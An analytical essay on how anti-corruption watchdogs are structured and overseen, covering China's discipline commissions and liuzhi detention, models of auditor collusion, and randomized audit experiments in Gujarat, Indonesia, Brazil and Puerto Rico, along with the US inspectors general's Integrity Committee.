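China's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) enforces the Communist Party's rules, which cover loyalty and private conduct as well as bribery. In March 2018 the legislature passed a Supervision Law that gave the CCDI a state partner, the National Supervisory Commission. The vote was 2,914 to 28, according to NPC Observer's *Supervision Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

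The CCDI and the state commission are separate mainly in name. They share offices and staff, and the party's plan describes them as "one set of working institutions with two differently named organs" (Horsley, *What’s so controversial about China’s new anti-corruption body?*). In 2018 the CCDI's head sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, while the state commission's director was his deputy at the CCDI. The legislature elects the director and formally oversees the state commission, but the commission also supervises the legislature's officials, which gives them a reason not to scrutinize it too closely.

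The state commission mainly brings more people under supervision. Party members made up about 80% of civil servants and 95% of leading officials, so the CCDI could already discipline most people in important posts. The law extended supervision to everyone who exercises public power, including managers of state companies, hospitals and universities and members of village committees. Horsley notes that this doubled or tripled the number of people under supervision in some regions. The armed forces have a separate system.

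Commissions also station teams inside ministries, state companies and other public bodies. Under the National People's Congress' *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024), a team answers to the commission that sent it, and since June 2025 some teams have been able to send their own teams to lower-level universities and companies. Like an American inspector general, a team works close to the officials it examines, but the minister cannot dismiss its head. Unlike an inspector general, it can punish people, but it has no duty to send its findings to an independent legislature or to publish them.

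This independence comes from the level above, so the central commission lacks it. Under the party's constitution, a provincial commission that suspects a member of its own province's party standing committee refers the case to the central commission. The central commission has no commission above it, and it needs the party leadership's approval to open a case against a Central Committee member. It did bring down Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Politburo Standing Committee, but only after he had retired and the new leadership had agreed. *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection* quotes the commission's January 2026 communiqué, in which its leaders report having "deeply studied" the latest volume of Xi Jinping's writings.

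### Detention without a lawyer

The commissions' most feared power is *liuzhi*, or retention in custody. To use it, investigators must have some evidence of a serious offence and a reason to hold the suspect, such as a complex case or a risk that he will flee, kill himself or destroy evidence. The commission's leaders decide whether to detain him. City and county commissions need approval from the level above, while provincial ones only have to notify the national commission. No judge or prosecutor takes part, and detainees cannot see a lawyer until the criminal stage of the case. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that commissions ordered about 26,000 detentions in 2023.

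China's 2018 law allowed three months of detention and one extension of three more. Zhu and Wei's *Supervision Law (Amendment)* (2024) compares this with the version in force since June 2025, under which the national commission can allow two further months if the suspect may face ten years or more in prison. It can also restart the original six-month limit once if investigators find another major crime. The maximum is therefore 14 months, a figure that Caixin's *China Bolsters Graft Watchdog With New Powers* (2025) also gives. The official reason for the two extra months is that investigators could not finish complicated cases in time, according to China Daily's *Revised anti-graft law stresses supervisory procedures* (2024).

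The amendment also introduced three milder measures:

- Investigators can compel a suspect to appear for up to 12 hours, or 24 if they are considering custody.
- They can order a suspect to stay in his home city and be available for questioning for up to 12 months.
- They can hold someone for up to ten days if he has turned himself in or confessed and might flee or kill himself.

These could spare some people *liuzhi*, though they also let commissions restrict people whom they could not have detained before.

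The Chinese government can fairly say that *liuzhi* improved on *shuanggui*, the earlier practice in which the CCDI held party members in secret with no basis in state law. The Supervision Law sets time limits, bans violence and requires investigators to record interrogations. Since 2025, detainees and their close relatives have also been able to ask for a milder measure, and the commission must answer within three days and explain any refusal.

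However, a detainee can enforce these rules only by complaining to the commission that holds him and then to the one above it. Amnesty International warned in 2018 that such detention, with no outside check, increases the risk of torture and forced confessions. *Criticizing Supervisory Detention of China* (2021) argues that the constitution treats supervision as separate from criminal justice, yet *liuzhi* works much like an arrest, since investigators lock a suspect up and question him to obtain a confession. The suspect does not, however, get the protections of criminal procedure.

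### What the punishment figures show

The commissions publish totals every quarter. The 2025 figures below come from Chinascope's *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025*, and the 2026 figures come from 董 and 孙's *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人 包括105名省部级及以上干部* (2026). "Senior" means at the rank of deputy provincial governor, deputy minister or higher.

| | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
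| Cases opened | 1.012 million | 800,000 |
| People punished | 983,000 | 680,000 |
| Senior officials newly under investigation | 115 | 73 |
| Senior officials punished | 69 | 105 |
| People investigated for paying bribes | 33,000 | 29,000 |

The 2025 totals were records. In 2024 the commissions punished 889,000 people and opened cases against 73 senior officials, according to Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. They punished more senior officials in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, probably because many cases from 2025 had finished by then.

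Most of the people punished are minor figures, and most of the penalties are mild. About 467,000 of the 680,000 people punished in 2026 worked outside the ranks of officials, in places such as villages and companies. The commissions also count talks and criticism short of formal punishment, which made up half of all their actions in that period. Light penalties made up another 41%, and suspected crimes and other very serious violations only 4%. Few cases reach a court. Prosecutors charged just over 26,000 people with duty-related crimes in the first 11 months of 2025, according to China Daily's *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025* (2026), or about one for every 35 people the commissions punished that year.

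Sources differ even on the number of senior cases. Xinhua's *China maintains strong momentum in anti-corruption drive* (2026) gives 65 officials under central management for 2025, while Yang's *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (2026) gives 181. The lower figure probably covers only cases that the CCDI announced by name. The party centre directly manages roughly 3,000 officials, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), so 181 cases would be about 6% of them in a single year. The true share is somewhat lower if some of the 181 had already retired, but still high enough to worry officials in that group.

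The figures show how active the commissions are and which ranks they reach. They cannot show whether corruption is rising or falling, because a higher total may reflect more investigators or a stricter rule on banquets. They also do not show how many of the accused were guilty. Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China’s Anti-Corruption Campaign*, studied more than 1,000 investigations announced between late 2012 and September 2015 and could not find one that ended in dropped charges or exoneration. Investigators may well wait until they have strong evidence, but outsiders cannot check this when no one is cleared.

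### Factional weapon or real discipline

Xi began the present campaign soon after he became party leader in November 2012. The party presents it as an attack on corruption that was eroding its public support, while critics see a purge of Xi's rivals. The campaign should have hit the most corrupt places and people if the party is right, and hit rivals but spared friends if the critics are.

Lorentzen and Lu tested both predictions. They first used press and party reports to map patronage ties among the fallen officials. Three men were at the centre of the largest network: Zhou Yongkang, who had run the security services; Ling Jihua, a close adviser to the previous leader; and Su Rong, a former party secretary of Jiangxi province. None of them was competing with Xi for the leadership. Bo Xilai, who might have been, ranked only 49th because few of his associates had fallen. His low rank is weaker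 evidence against a purge than it looks, because he had lost his posts before the campaign began and was no longer much of a threat.

They then ran statistical tests on four sets of data.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 private firms in 23 cities, surveyed in 2012 | Firms' complaints about corruption, courts and permits, against later investigations in the same city | Cities with more complaints had more investigations, though not every measure was statistically significant |
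| 549 terms served by city leaders, 2006–2012 | Promotion against economic growth, in the three provinces where Zhou, Ling and Su had most influence and in the rest of China | Faster growth than in neighbouring cities helped leaders elsewhere but not in the three provinces, where leaders with more corrupt colleagues did better |
| 486 city leaders | Promotion despite slow growth and no experience in the provincial general office, against later investigation | The combination added about 12 percentage points to the risk, beyond the separate effects of promotion and a weak record |
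| 322 provincial leaders in office in 2012 | Possible ties to Xi, against later investigation | None of the 41 with possible ties fell, compared with 27 of the other 281 |

The first three tests support the party's account. Officials who had risen without an obvious reason, and who may have bought their posts, were more likely to fall. The last test supports the critics. If the 41 had fallen at the same rate as everyone else, about four would have fallen. Lorentzen and Lu put the probability of such a lopsided result arising by chance at about 3%.

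That result is fragile, since a single investigation among the 41 would have made it statistically insignificant. An official counts as connected to Xi if the two shared a home province, university or workplace, so some of these officials may hardly have known him. Xi's associates might also have been less corrupt than average, though Lorentzen and Lu think reports of his family's wealth make this hard to believe. Ties to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee gave no clear protection, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

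Lorentzen and Lu conclude that Xi's anti-corruption campaign both fought corruption and strengthened him, which seems right. When many officials take bribes, a leader can choose whom to pursue without framing anyone. Their tests provide stronger evidence that the officials brought down were plausible targets than about whether equally corrupt officials were left alone.

Their data end in 2015, and a possible connection to Xi has since come to offer less protection. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong and Miao Hua, two senior military officers whom many observers had considered close to him, though the armed forces' own discipline system handled those cases. The charges have also changed. CCP Watch's *The National Supervision Commission* (2019) found that a growing number of fallen officials were explicitly accused of opposing the central leadership's programme. When disloyalty is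 a breach of discipline, the two readings of the campaign are harder to tell apart. *Decline of Factions* treats the campaign as a broad purge in which officials below the top cannot reliably know what will keep them safe.

There is also evidence that the campaign changed behaviour. Lorentzen and Lu cite research which found that imports of conspicuous luxury goods fell, and that cities registered fewer new cars after surprise visits by inspectors. Chen and Kung studied land sales and found that the steep discounts given to politically connected firms shrank sharply as the campaign spread. This is better evidence than the fall in luxury imports, because officials can stop buying luxury watches and still take bribes.

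However, exposing corruption may have lost the party some support. Wang and Dickson (2021) compared surveys from before and during the campaign and argue that investigations can undermine support for a regime by revealing how corrupt its officials were.

### How the commissions police their own staff

Investigators who can detain rich officials for months are obvious targets for bribery. According to Yang (2026), the commissions received more than 40,200 reports about their own staff in 2025, opened cases against 4,119 staff members, punished 3,763 and sent 234 to the judicial authorities. Four of those punished held ministerial rank.

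Special internal units handle these cases. According to CCP Watch, the national body also reorganised its departments in 2019 to separate supervision from investigation, so that no single department handles a case from first suspicion to conclusion. Staff must withdraw from cases that involve their relatives or their own interests. For three years after they resign or retire, they may not take related jobs that could create a conflict of interest. Since June 2025, a commission can detain one of its own employees for up to seven days on suspicion of a serious offence, and can then move the employee to *liuzhi*. Commissions can also invite outsiders to monitor their work, and people's congresses can hear reports and ask questions.

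The numbers suggest that the internal units do real work, but the commissions choose the outside monitors, and the party leads the congresses. The law also requires investigators to report and record any attempt by commission staff to ask about a case or plead for a suspect, but that article does not mention party leaders. The system may therefore catch investigators who drop cases for money, but it is poorly suited to catching those who do so on instructions from above.

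## Collusion and the oversight of the watchdogs themselves

Officials have reason to bribe an investigator who can end their careers, so China's commissions keep special units to watch their own staff. Economists have worked out roughly what it costs to keep such an investigator honest, and a large experiment in India tested one way of doing so. In the United States, a committee made up mostly of inspectors general investigates other inspectors general, and a bill in Congress would abolish the committee.

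### What an honest report costs

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole modelled collusion between a supervisor and an agent. If the two cannot make secret deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie.

Secret deals ruin this arrangement, because a supervisor on a flat wage loses nothing by lying and even a small favour can buy a false report. Tirole's example is an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the employer sees only the delivery and the engineer's report, the engineer and the worker do best by reporting few faults and sharing the gain, so the employer learns nothing from the report and might as well not hire the engineer.

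A simpler version of the model gives the minimum reward for honest reporting. Let *G* be what the agent gains if a finding stays hidden, and *k* the share of that gain that can reach the supervisor. Some value is usually lost in the transfer, because cash is risky and a go-between takes a cut. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces this idea of costly side deals to a later model by Tirole, from 1992. The agent will pay at most *G*, so the supervisor can receive at most *kG* for keeping quiet. The principal therefore has to offer at least *kG* for reporting.

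Suppose officials who overpaid for ambulances will keep €200,000 in kickbacks if the auditor stays silent, and 40% of any bribe they pay would reach the auditor. The auditor could then get up to €80,000 for silence, so the minister must offer at least that much for a report. If one audit in four finds something, the rewards average €20,000 per audit, which is cheap if a finding saves €1 million.

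The minister can pay auditors a smaller reward for reporting what they find if someone repeats one audit in five. If an auditor caught hiding evidence loses €150,000 in future work, hiding it has an expected cost of €30,000, and a reward of €50,000 is enough. This assumes that auditors can hide evidence but cannot invent it. If they can invent it, a ministry that pays for findings will get many, some of them false.

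Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be non-monetary, and these can be harder to outbid. An agency head who can reappoint an auditor doesn't need €200,000. If the auditor would earn €30,000 a year less elsewhere, a second five-year term is worth €150,000, nearly twice the largest bribe in the example. Reappointment costs the agency head nothing and is legal, and a promotion works the same way.

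It is harder to put a monetary value on friendly relations. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that managers in two French state organisations learned little about the workshops from the foremen, because the foremen mostly sided with the workers. Nobody can go to court over an unreturned favour, so such arrangements depend on people expecting to deal with each other for years. Tirole thought this helped to explain why governments move civil servants around and why organisations rely so heavily on impersonal rules.

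A watchdog can also agree in advance not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when investigating costs little and is likely to uncover something. A complicated defence contract is expensive to audit and the audit may find nothing, so an auditor can easily excuse never opening the file.

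### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

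Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
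- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of them too. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

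The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same season reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most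 extreme readings are capped.

The experiment could not show which change mattered most, because the first three were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else that happened then could explain the jump. Under the old system, most readings were unreliable even though there was a limit on how long an auditor could stay with a plant, so rotation alone was not enough.

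J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose one.

The Gujarat results are unusually good evidence, but pollution is unusually easy to check because someone else with the same equipment can repeat a reading ten days later. Nobody can repeat an interview with a frightened witness that way, and it is hard to tell whether an IG should have opened an inquiry at all.

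### Who investigates inspectors general

Since 1988 IGs' offices have had to undergo peer review, in which another federal audit office checks their internal controls and whether they follow auditing standards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reviewers can spot missing evidence or a badly planned audit, but they are much less likely to notice if an IG audits travel claims well and avoids auditing a contract that the department's secretary favours.

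The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created in 2008, sets standards, trains staff and recommends candidates for vacant posts. It has more than 70 members, whose offices provide most of its funding. Its Integrity Committee handles complaints of misconduct against IGs and their senior staff, but criminal allegations go to the Justice Department. Most of the committee's members are themselves IGs, and the other two are officials from the FBI and the government's ethics office.

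The committee has no investigators of its own. When it decides that a complaint needs a full investigation, it asks another IG's office to do the work and repays the cost. It then decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. It cannot punish anyone, but it reports to whoever appointed the accused, which for a cabinet department means the president.

This means IGs judge people they meet at council meetings, whose offices may one day review theirs. They have the expertise, but the goodwill they can earn from colleagues is a reward that is hard to trace. People accused of misconduct fear instead that their peers will settle scores in a process outsiders cannot follow.

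GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) examined the committee's work from October 2020 to March 2025. The committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. One programme manager decided alone which complaints were frivolous. The committee's written standards required a lawyer to check those decisions, but none had done so since January 2021.

About three-quarters of the cases missed at least one deadline in the early stages. The law gives the committee 150 days to finish an investigation, after which it must keep Congress informed. The five completed investigations whose files GAO read took between 427 and 1,246 days. GAO did not choose them at random, so the other ten may have gone faster, but committee officials said they struggled to find IGs willing to lend staff and treat the work as a priority. The borrowed investigators failed to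 send 37 of 90 monthly progress reports, and the committee said it had no way to force them to.

In four of the five cases the committee's conclusions differed from those of its investigators, and its final reports did not explain why. In one, investigators found that an official had not been candid with them. The committee attributed this to the four years between the events and the investigation, and cleared the official of that allegation. A committee can legitimately overrule its investigators, just as judges often reject prosecutors' arguments, but it should give reasons, as judges do.

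The Defense and Agriculture departments' IGs use permanent teams of trained investigators for complaints about senior officials. The council agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but these mostly concern deadlines, records and explanations, and none would give the committee such a team.

### The case of Joseph Cuffari

The committee spent years investigating Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG who later accused his department of obstructing him in 2026. Former senior employees said he had retaliated against them. His office had hired a law firm in 2020 to investigate them, at a cost of about $1.4 million. The committee also looked into what he had told the Senate before his confirmation in 2019.

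Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, sued to stop an inquiry into his conduct by the Integrity Committee of the federal inspectors general's council, and failed. In October 2024 the committee told President Biden that Cuffari had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct, and it recommended action up to and including removal. Cuffari disputed the findings, and both Biden and Trump left him in office.

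*Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas, 2026) describes the Republican view of the case. In June 2024 the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported allegations that the committee was singling out Cuffari after he criticised Biden's border policies. In September 2024 House Republicans asked GAO to examine the committee.

The main allegations against Cuffari concerned events in 2019 and 2020, before Biden took office, so they did not begin as revenge for his border reports. The committee could still have pursued him harder than it pursued others. GAO's review does not settle this, because GAO tested whether the committee followed its own rules, not whether it treated each party's appointees alike. The committee takes years over a case and gives few reasons, so it has little evidence of fairness to show a sceptic.

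### The council loses its money

In late September 2025 the White House budget office decided not to release any of the council's money for the year starting 1 October, which left the council unable to spend the more than $27 million in its account. CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which other groups also signed, gives a detailed account from the council's side. The council's money does not expire at the end of the year, so the government shutdown that also began on 1 October does not explain the closure.

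The council sent its staff home, and its Integrity Committee, training programmes and websites stopped operating. The budget office called IGs "corrupt, partisan" and said that they "in some cases, have lied to the public". CREW says the office offered no evidence.

The council reopened after 48 days, following pressure from Republican senators Charles Grassley and Susan Collins. The budget office released nearly $4.3 million, which the council could use only for salaries, expenses and payments the law required. Since then the office has released money one quarter at a time. By the end of January 2026 the council had committed $3.2 million, compared with more than $8.8 million at the same point a year earlier.

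### The bill to abolish the council

H.R. 9725 would abolish the council. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (Comer, 2026), by the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, would give most of the council's work to the director of the White House budget office. The director would set standards for IGs' staff and inspections, plan joint projects across government, settle disputes between IGs and run the website that publishes their reports. A federal police training agency would take over training and the council's remaining money. The Integrity Committee would disappear, and the list of transferred duties does not include investigating IGs.

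Supporters mainly cite the Integrity Committee's record. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the council on 1 July that it had raised concerns about the Integrity Committee's "opacity and failures" for almost five years. Its Republican leaders said that, because of GAO's findings, they had to consider every option, including taking the job of investigating IGs away from the council. Supporters can also argue that a council of unelected officials should not police itself, and that the budget director at least answers to an elected president.

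CREW replies that the director answers too directly to the president. IGs audit the president's agencies, and the budget office had just cut off their council's money. CREW would rather keep the Integrity Committee and make it carry out GAO's recommendations. It adds that the administration's staff cuts in IGs' offices had slowed the committee's investigations.

A former Homeland Security IG makes a different argument in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs*. In 2015, when the Justice Department's lawyers limited IGs' access to records, the council organised a letter of protest that more than 60 IGs signed. Nobody in the Obama administration cleared the letter, and Congress restored the access the following year. The president's budget office would be very unlikely to organise such a letter. But he goes too far in warning that the budget office would supervise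 what IGs tell Congress, because the duties the bill transfers do not include that power.

The opponents have the better case. GAO's findings justify giving the Integrity Committee its own investigators or moving its work to another independent body, but they don't cover who should write auditing standards or settle disputes between IGs. Abolishing the committee without a replacement would also protect bad IGs, including any whom critics consider too close to the administration. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that former leaders of the council have proposed reforming it instead.

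The House Oversight Committee approved the bill before the August 2026 recess. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What each remedy costs in expertise

The usual remedies for collusion are all meant to make it harder to reward a watchdog for staying silent. Some also leave the watchdog knowing less about the body it examines.

| Remedy | Effect on collusion | Cost in expertise |
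|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Leaves less time to build friendships and trade favours | High, because each newcomer has to learn the organisation again |
| Random assignment | Stops the overseen body from choosing a lenient auditor | Moderate, because the auditor may know little about that kind of work |
| Outside payment | Removes the fear of losing a client | Low, if the payer knows what a proper audit costs |
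| Peer review | Adds a second opinion on the work | Low, because the reviewers are experts, but they are also colleagues |
| Overlapping watchdogs | Forces the agent to buy silence from everyone | High where specialists are scarce, because each office needs its own |

Overlapping audits are easier to justify by Tirole's analysis than on budget grounds. If two auditors both find the evidence about the ambulances, the officials must split their €200,000 between the two auditors, and a reward of €40,000 each is enough to keep both honest. The total reward is no higher than it was for one auditor, but the minister now pays two salaries. Each auditor may also assume that the other is checking the difficult parts.

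Where the overseen body currently pays its own auditor, outside payment is the best value, since it removes a conflict of interest and lets the auditor stay long enough to learn the subject. Outside payment would not have helped the Integrity Committee much, because its investigators' salaries were never the main problem. A small permanent staff whose careers do not depend on other IGs would suit the committee better.

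Rotation needs the most care because a new auditor can measure a factory's smoke on the first morning but may need a year to understand a weapons programme. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a client's books. As a compromise, American law on company audits requires the partner in charge to change every five years but lets the audit firm stay. The new partner has no old loyalties and can ask the existing team where the figures come from.

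## What audits change

Even when an honest auditor finds an overpayment, nothing may change, because the minister can shelve the report and officials can steal from the next contract too. In Gujarat, plants with reliable auditors later polluted less, but few governments have run a similar test of their audits.

Auditors tend to go where they suspect trouble, so the offices they visit often look worse than the rest. Corruption also mostly stays hidden until an auditor arrives, so there is little to compare the findings with. The most convincing studies avoid both problems by using audits whose targets or timing were chosen at random.

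### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, followed 608 villages in Java about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme financed by the World Bank gave a typical village about $8,800 for the work. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. In randomly chosen villages, Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100%. Those villages learned of the coming audit after receiving their budget but before buying materials. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

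To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig ten small square holes in each road and measure the layers. They used these measurements and the size of the road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel the village had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so his team also built four short test roads and measured everything that went in, to allow for normal losses.

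In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Nearly all the theft came from billing for materials and labour that the village had not paid for, since the reported prices were accurate. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. Villages that had a first audit during construction did no better than those whose only audit came after the engineers had left.

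Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which project leaders accounted for the money, and in others it included anonymous comment forms with the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, because labourers had a personal stake in recovering their pay, while the benefit of exposing missing materials was shared by the whole village. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, apparently because neighbourhood heads gave them to people who would comment favourably.

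The result for audits is less precise than the headline figures suggest. In one version of the analysis, the reduction for roads alone is under five percentage points, too small to rule out chance, though the estimate stays at about nine points when Olken includes the culverts and walls that came with the roads. The experiment also covered only one round of projects, and Olken warns that auditors who return every year may start taking bribes.

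Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually missing receipts or improper tenders, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Even so, the audits probably paid for themselves, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

### Choosing towns by lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller's office (CGU) began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. It held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each selected town checking how the mayor had used federal money. The CGU published the findings and sent them to prosecutors. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits.

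The lottery helped researchers, but it also protected the auditors. The CGU belongs to the federal government, so an opposition mayor would normally suspect that the president had sent them. He could not easily say so when his own party had watched the draw. And if a minister wanted an ally spared or a rival investigated, the auditors could reply that the lottery decided whom they audited.

Choosing towns to audit by lottery cannot stop someone from softening a report afterwards. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, looked for this and found no sign that mayors with allies in state or federal government got gentler reports. The government also controlled the number of draws, which varied with the federal budget from seven in some years to one in others. A lottery also sends auditors to many clean towns, while a town with a well-documented scandal may wait years. An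 office that uses a lottery therefore needs another way to act on complaints.

### Voters and local radio

Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to study the municipal elections of October 2004. They compared 205 first-term mayors whose towns had an audit before the election with 168 whose towns had one afterwards. Only voters in the first group could read the audit's findings about their mayor before voting, and the lottery had decided which group each mayor was in.

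On average, an audit before the election made no clear difference to whether a mayor won again, but the effect depended on what the auditors had found. Roughly 40% of eligible mayors in the country won a second term. Two corrupt violations reduced the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and three reduced it by almost 14. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than that.

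Local radio made the effect stronger in both directions. In towns with one AM station, mayors lost 11 points after a report of two violations and gained 17 after a clean report.

These figures are fragile. The main estimate leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations, and when Ferraz and Finan include them, the effect of each violation falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant. They could not assign radio stations at random, though the radio result held after they accounted for differences in income, literacy and other local conditions. Election results also cannot show whether the next mayor stole less.

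### What frightened the mayors

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied corruption after an audit. Nobody had counted the corruption in towns without audits, so within each lottery from 2006 to 2013 they compared towns that the CGU had audited before with towns facing their first audit. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the towns with an earlier audit. Mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not measurably differ.

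That 8% effect is small next to Indonesia's, but it measures only what a past audit adds to the general threat of being audited, because every mayor in the comparison already knew that the lottery might pick his town. News of audits also spread. In towns with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, while towns without local media showed no such effect.

Mayors might have stolen less because they feared voters or because they feared the police. The effect was not measurably different for second-term mayors, who should have no reason to worry about elections because Brazilian law bars them from a third consecutive term. An audit also raised a town's chance of a later police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%. Avis and colleagues modelled mayors' choices and attributed 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. The exact share depends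 on the model's assumptions, but the simpler comparisons also point to fear of the police.

Newer work gives another reason to doubt that elections restrain mayors much. For *Ensaios em Compras Públicas*, a doctoral thesis on public purchasing, Sales used a large language model to classify Brazilian audit reports that earlier researchers had read by hand. Mayors who could run again appeared less corrupt, but the difference was smaller than in previous studies and statistically significant on only one of three measures.

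Avis and colleagues estimate that audits directly save 355,000 reais per town each year. This figure should be treated with more caution than the 8% fall in corrupt acts. They assume that the amount stolen also falls by 8%, but a mayor could commit fewer, larger frauds.

### Raising the risk of an audit

Few governments can afford to audit everyone, so it matters whether a moderate risk of audit is enough to deter corruption. In May 2009 the CGU drew 120 municipalities at random and wrote to tell their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their yearly audit risk from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig designed the experiment with the CGU. Their paper, *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), compares what auditors found in those 30 towns with what they found in towns at normal risk.

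When the risk of being audited rose, the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. Most of the fall came from purchases in which officials had restricted competition and could largely pick the supplier. The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on local health services, although patients often reported finding the clinic closed during opening hours or no doctor available.

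Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to how easily auditors can prove wrongdoing and how severely it is punished. A purchasing official has to document every step and can go to prison for fraud. A nurse who closes a clinic early can say that the patients are mistaken, and she risks at most her job. The higher risk of an audit also had no visible effect on a cash benefit for poor families, but there was little cheating to deter, because neighbours and programme staff can see how many children a family has and roughly what it earns.

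The experiment covered only federal money and a single year. Mayors may have moved their thefts to local funds, which the CGU did not check, or waited until the extra risk of an audit had passed. The results for purchasing come from audits of 30 high-risk towns, but they suggest that even when an audit is far from certain, the threat of one can deter a good deal of fraud where there is a paper trail.

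### Why the gains faded in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities and published the results since the 1950s (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Mayors could anticipate these audits. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe 2016) compares towns whose audits came shortly before an election with towns whose audits came shortly after one.

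Bobonis and colleagues found that corruption was about 67% lower in towns audited before the election, according to Zamboni and Litschig. By the next round of audits the difference had disappeared, even though voters had re-elected more of the mayors in those towns. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose mayors who respond to scrutiny but remain corruptible. A mayor who behaves well in the year of the audit gets a good report and another term, which begins after the auditors have left.

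A schedule set the timing of the audits, so the comparison is weaker than one based on a lottery and holds only if towns audited early and late were otherwise alike. The contrast with Brazil still makes sense, because a Brazilian mayor never knew when he would be audited and so never had a year when he could steal safely.

According to a follow-up draft, *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), reported corruption by a town's mayors and vice mayors rose by 51% where two-thirds of its neighbours had a well-timed audit. In Brazil, by contrast, audits of neighbouring towns reduced corruption. Mayors in Puerto Rico already knew the audit schedule, so they learned little about their own risk from a neighbour's audit. That could explain why they were not deterred, but not why they stole more. Such a large effect needs confirmation elsewhere.

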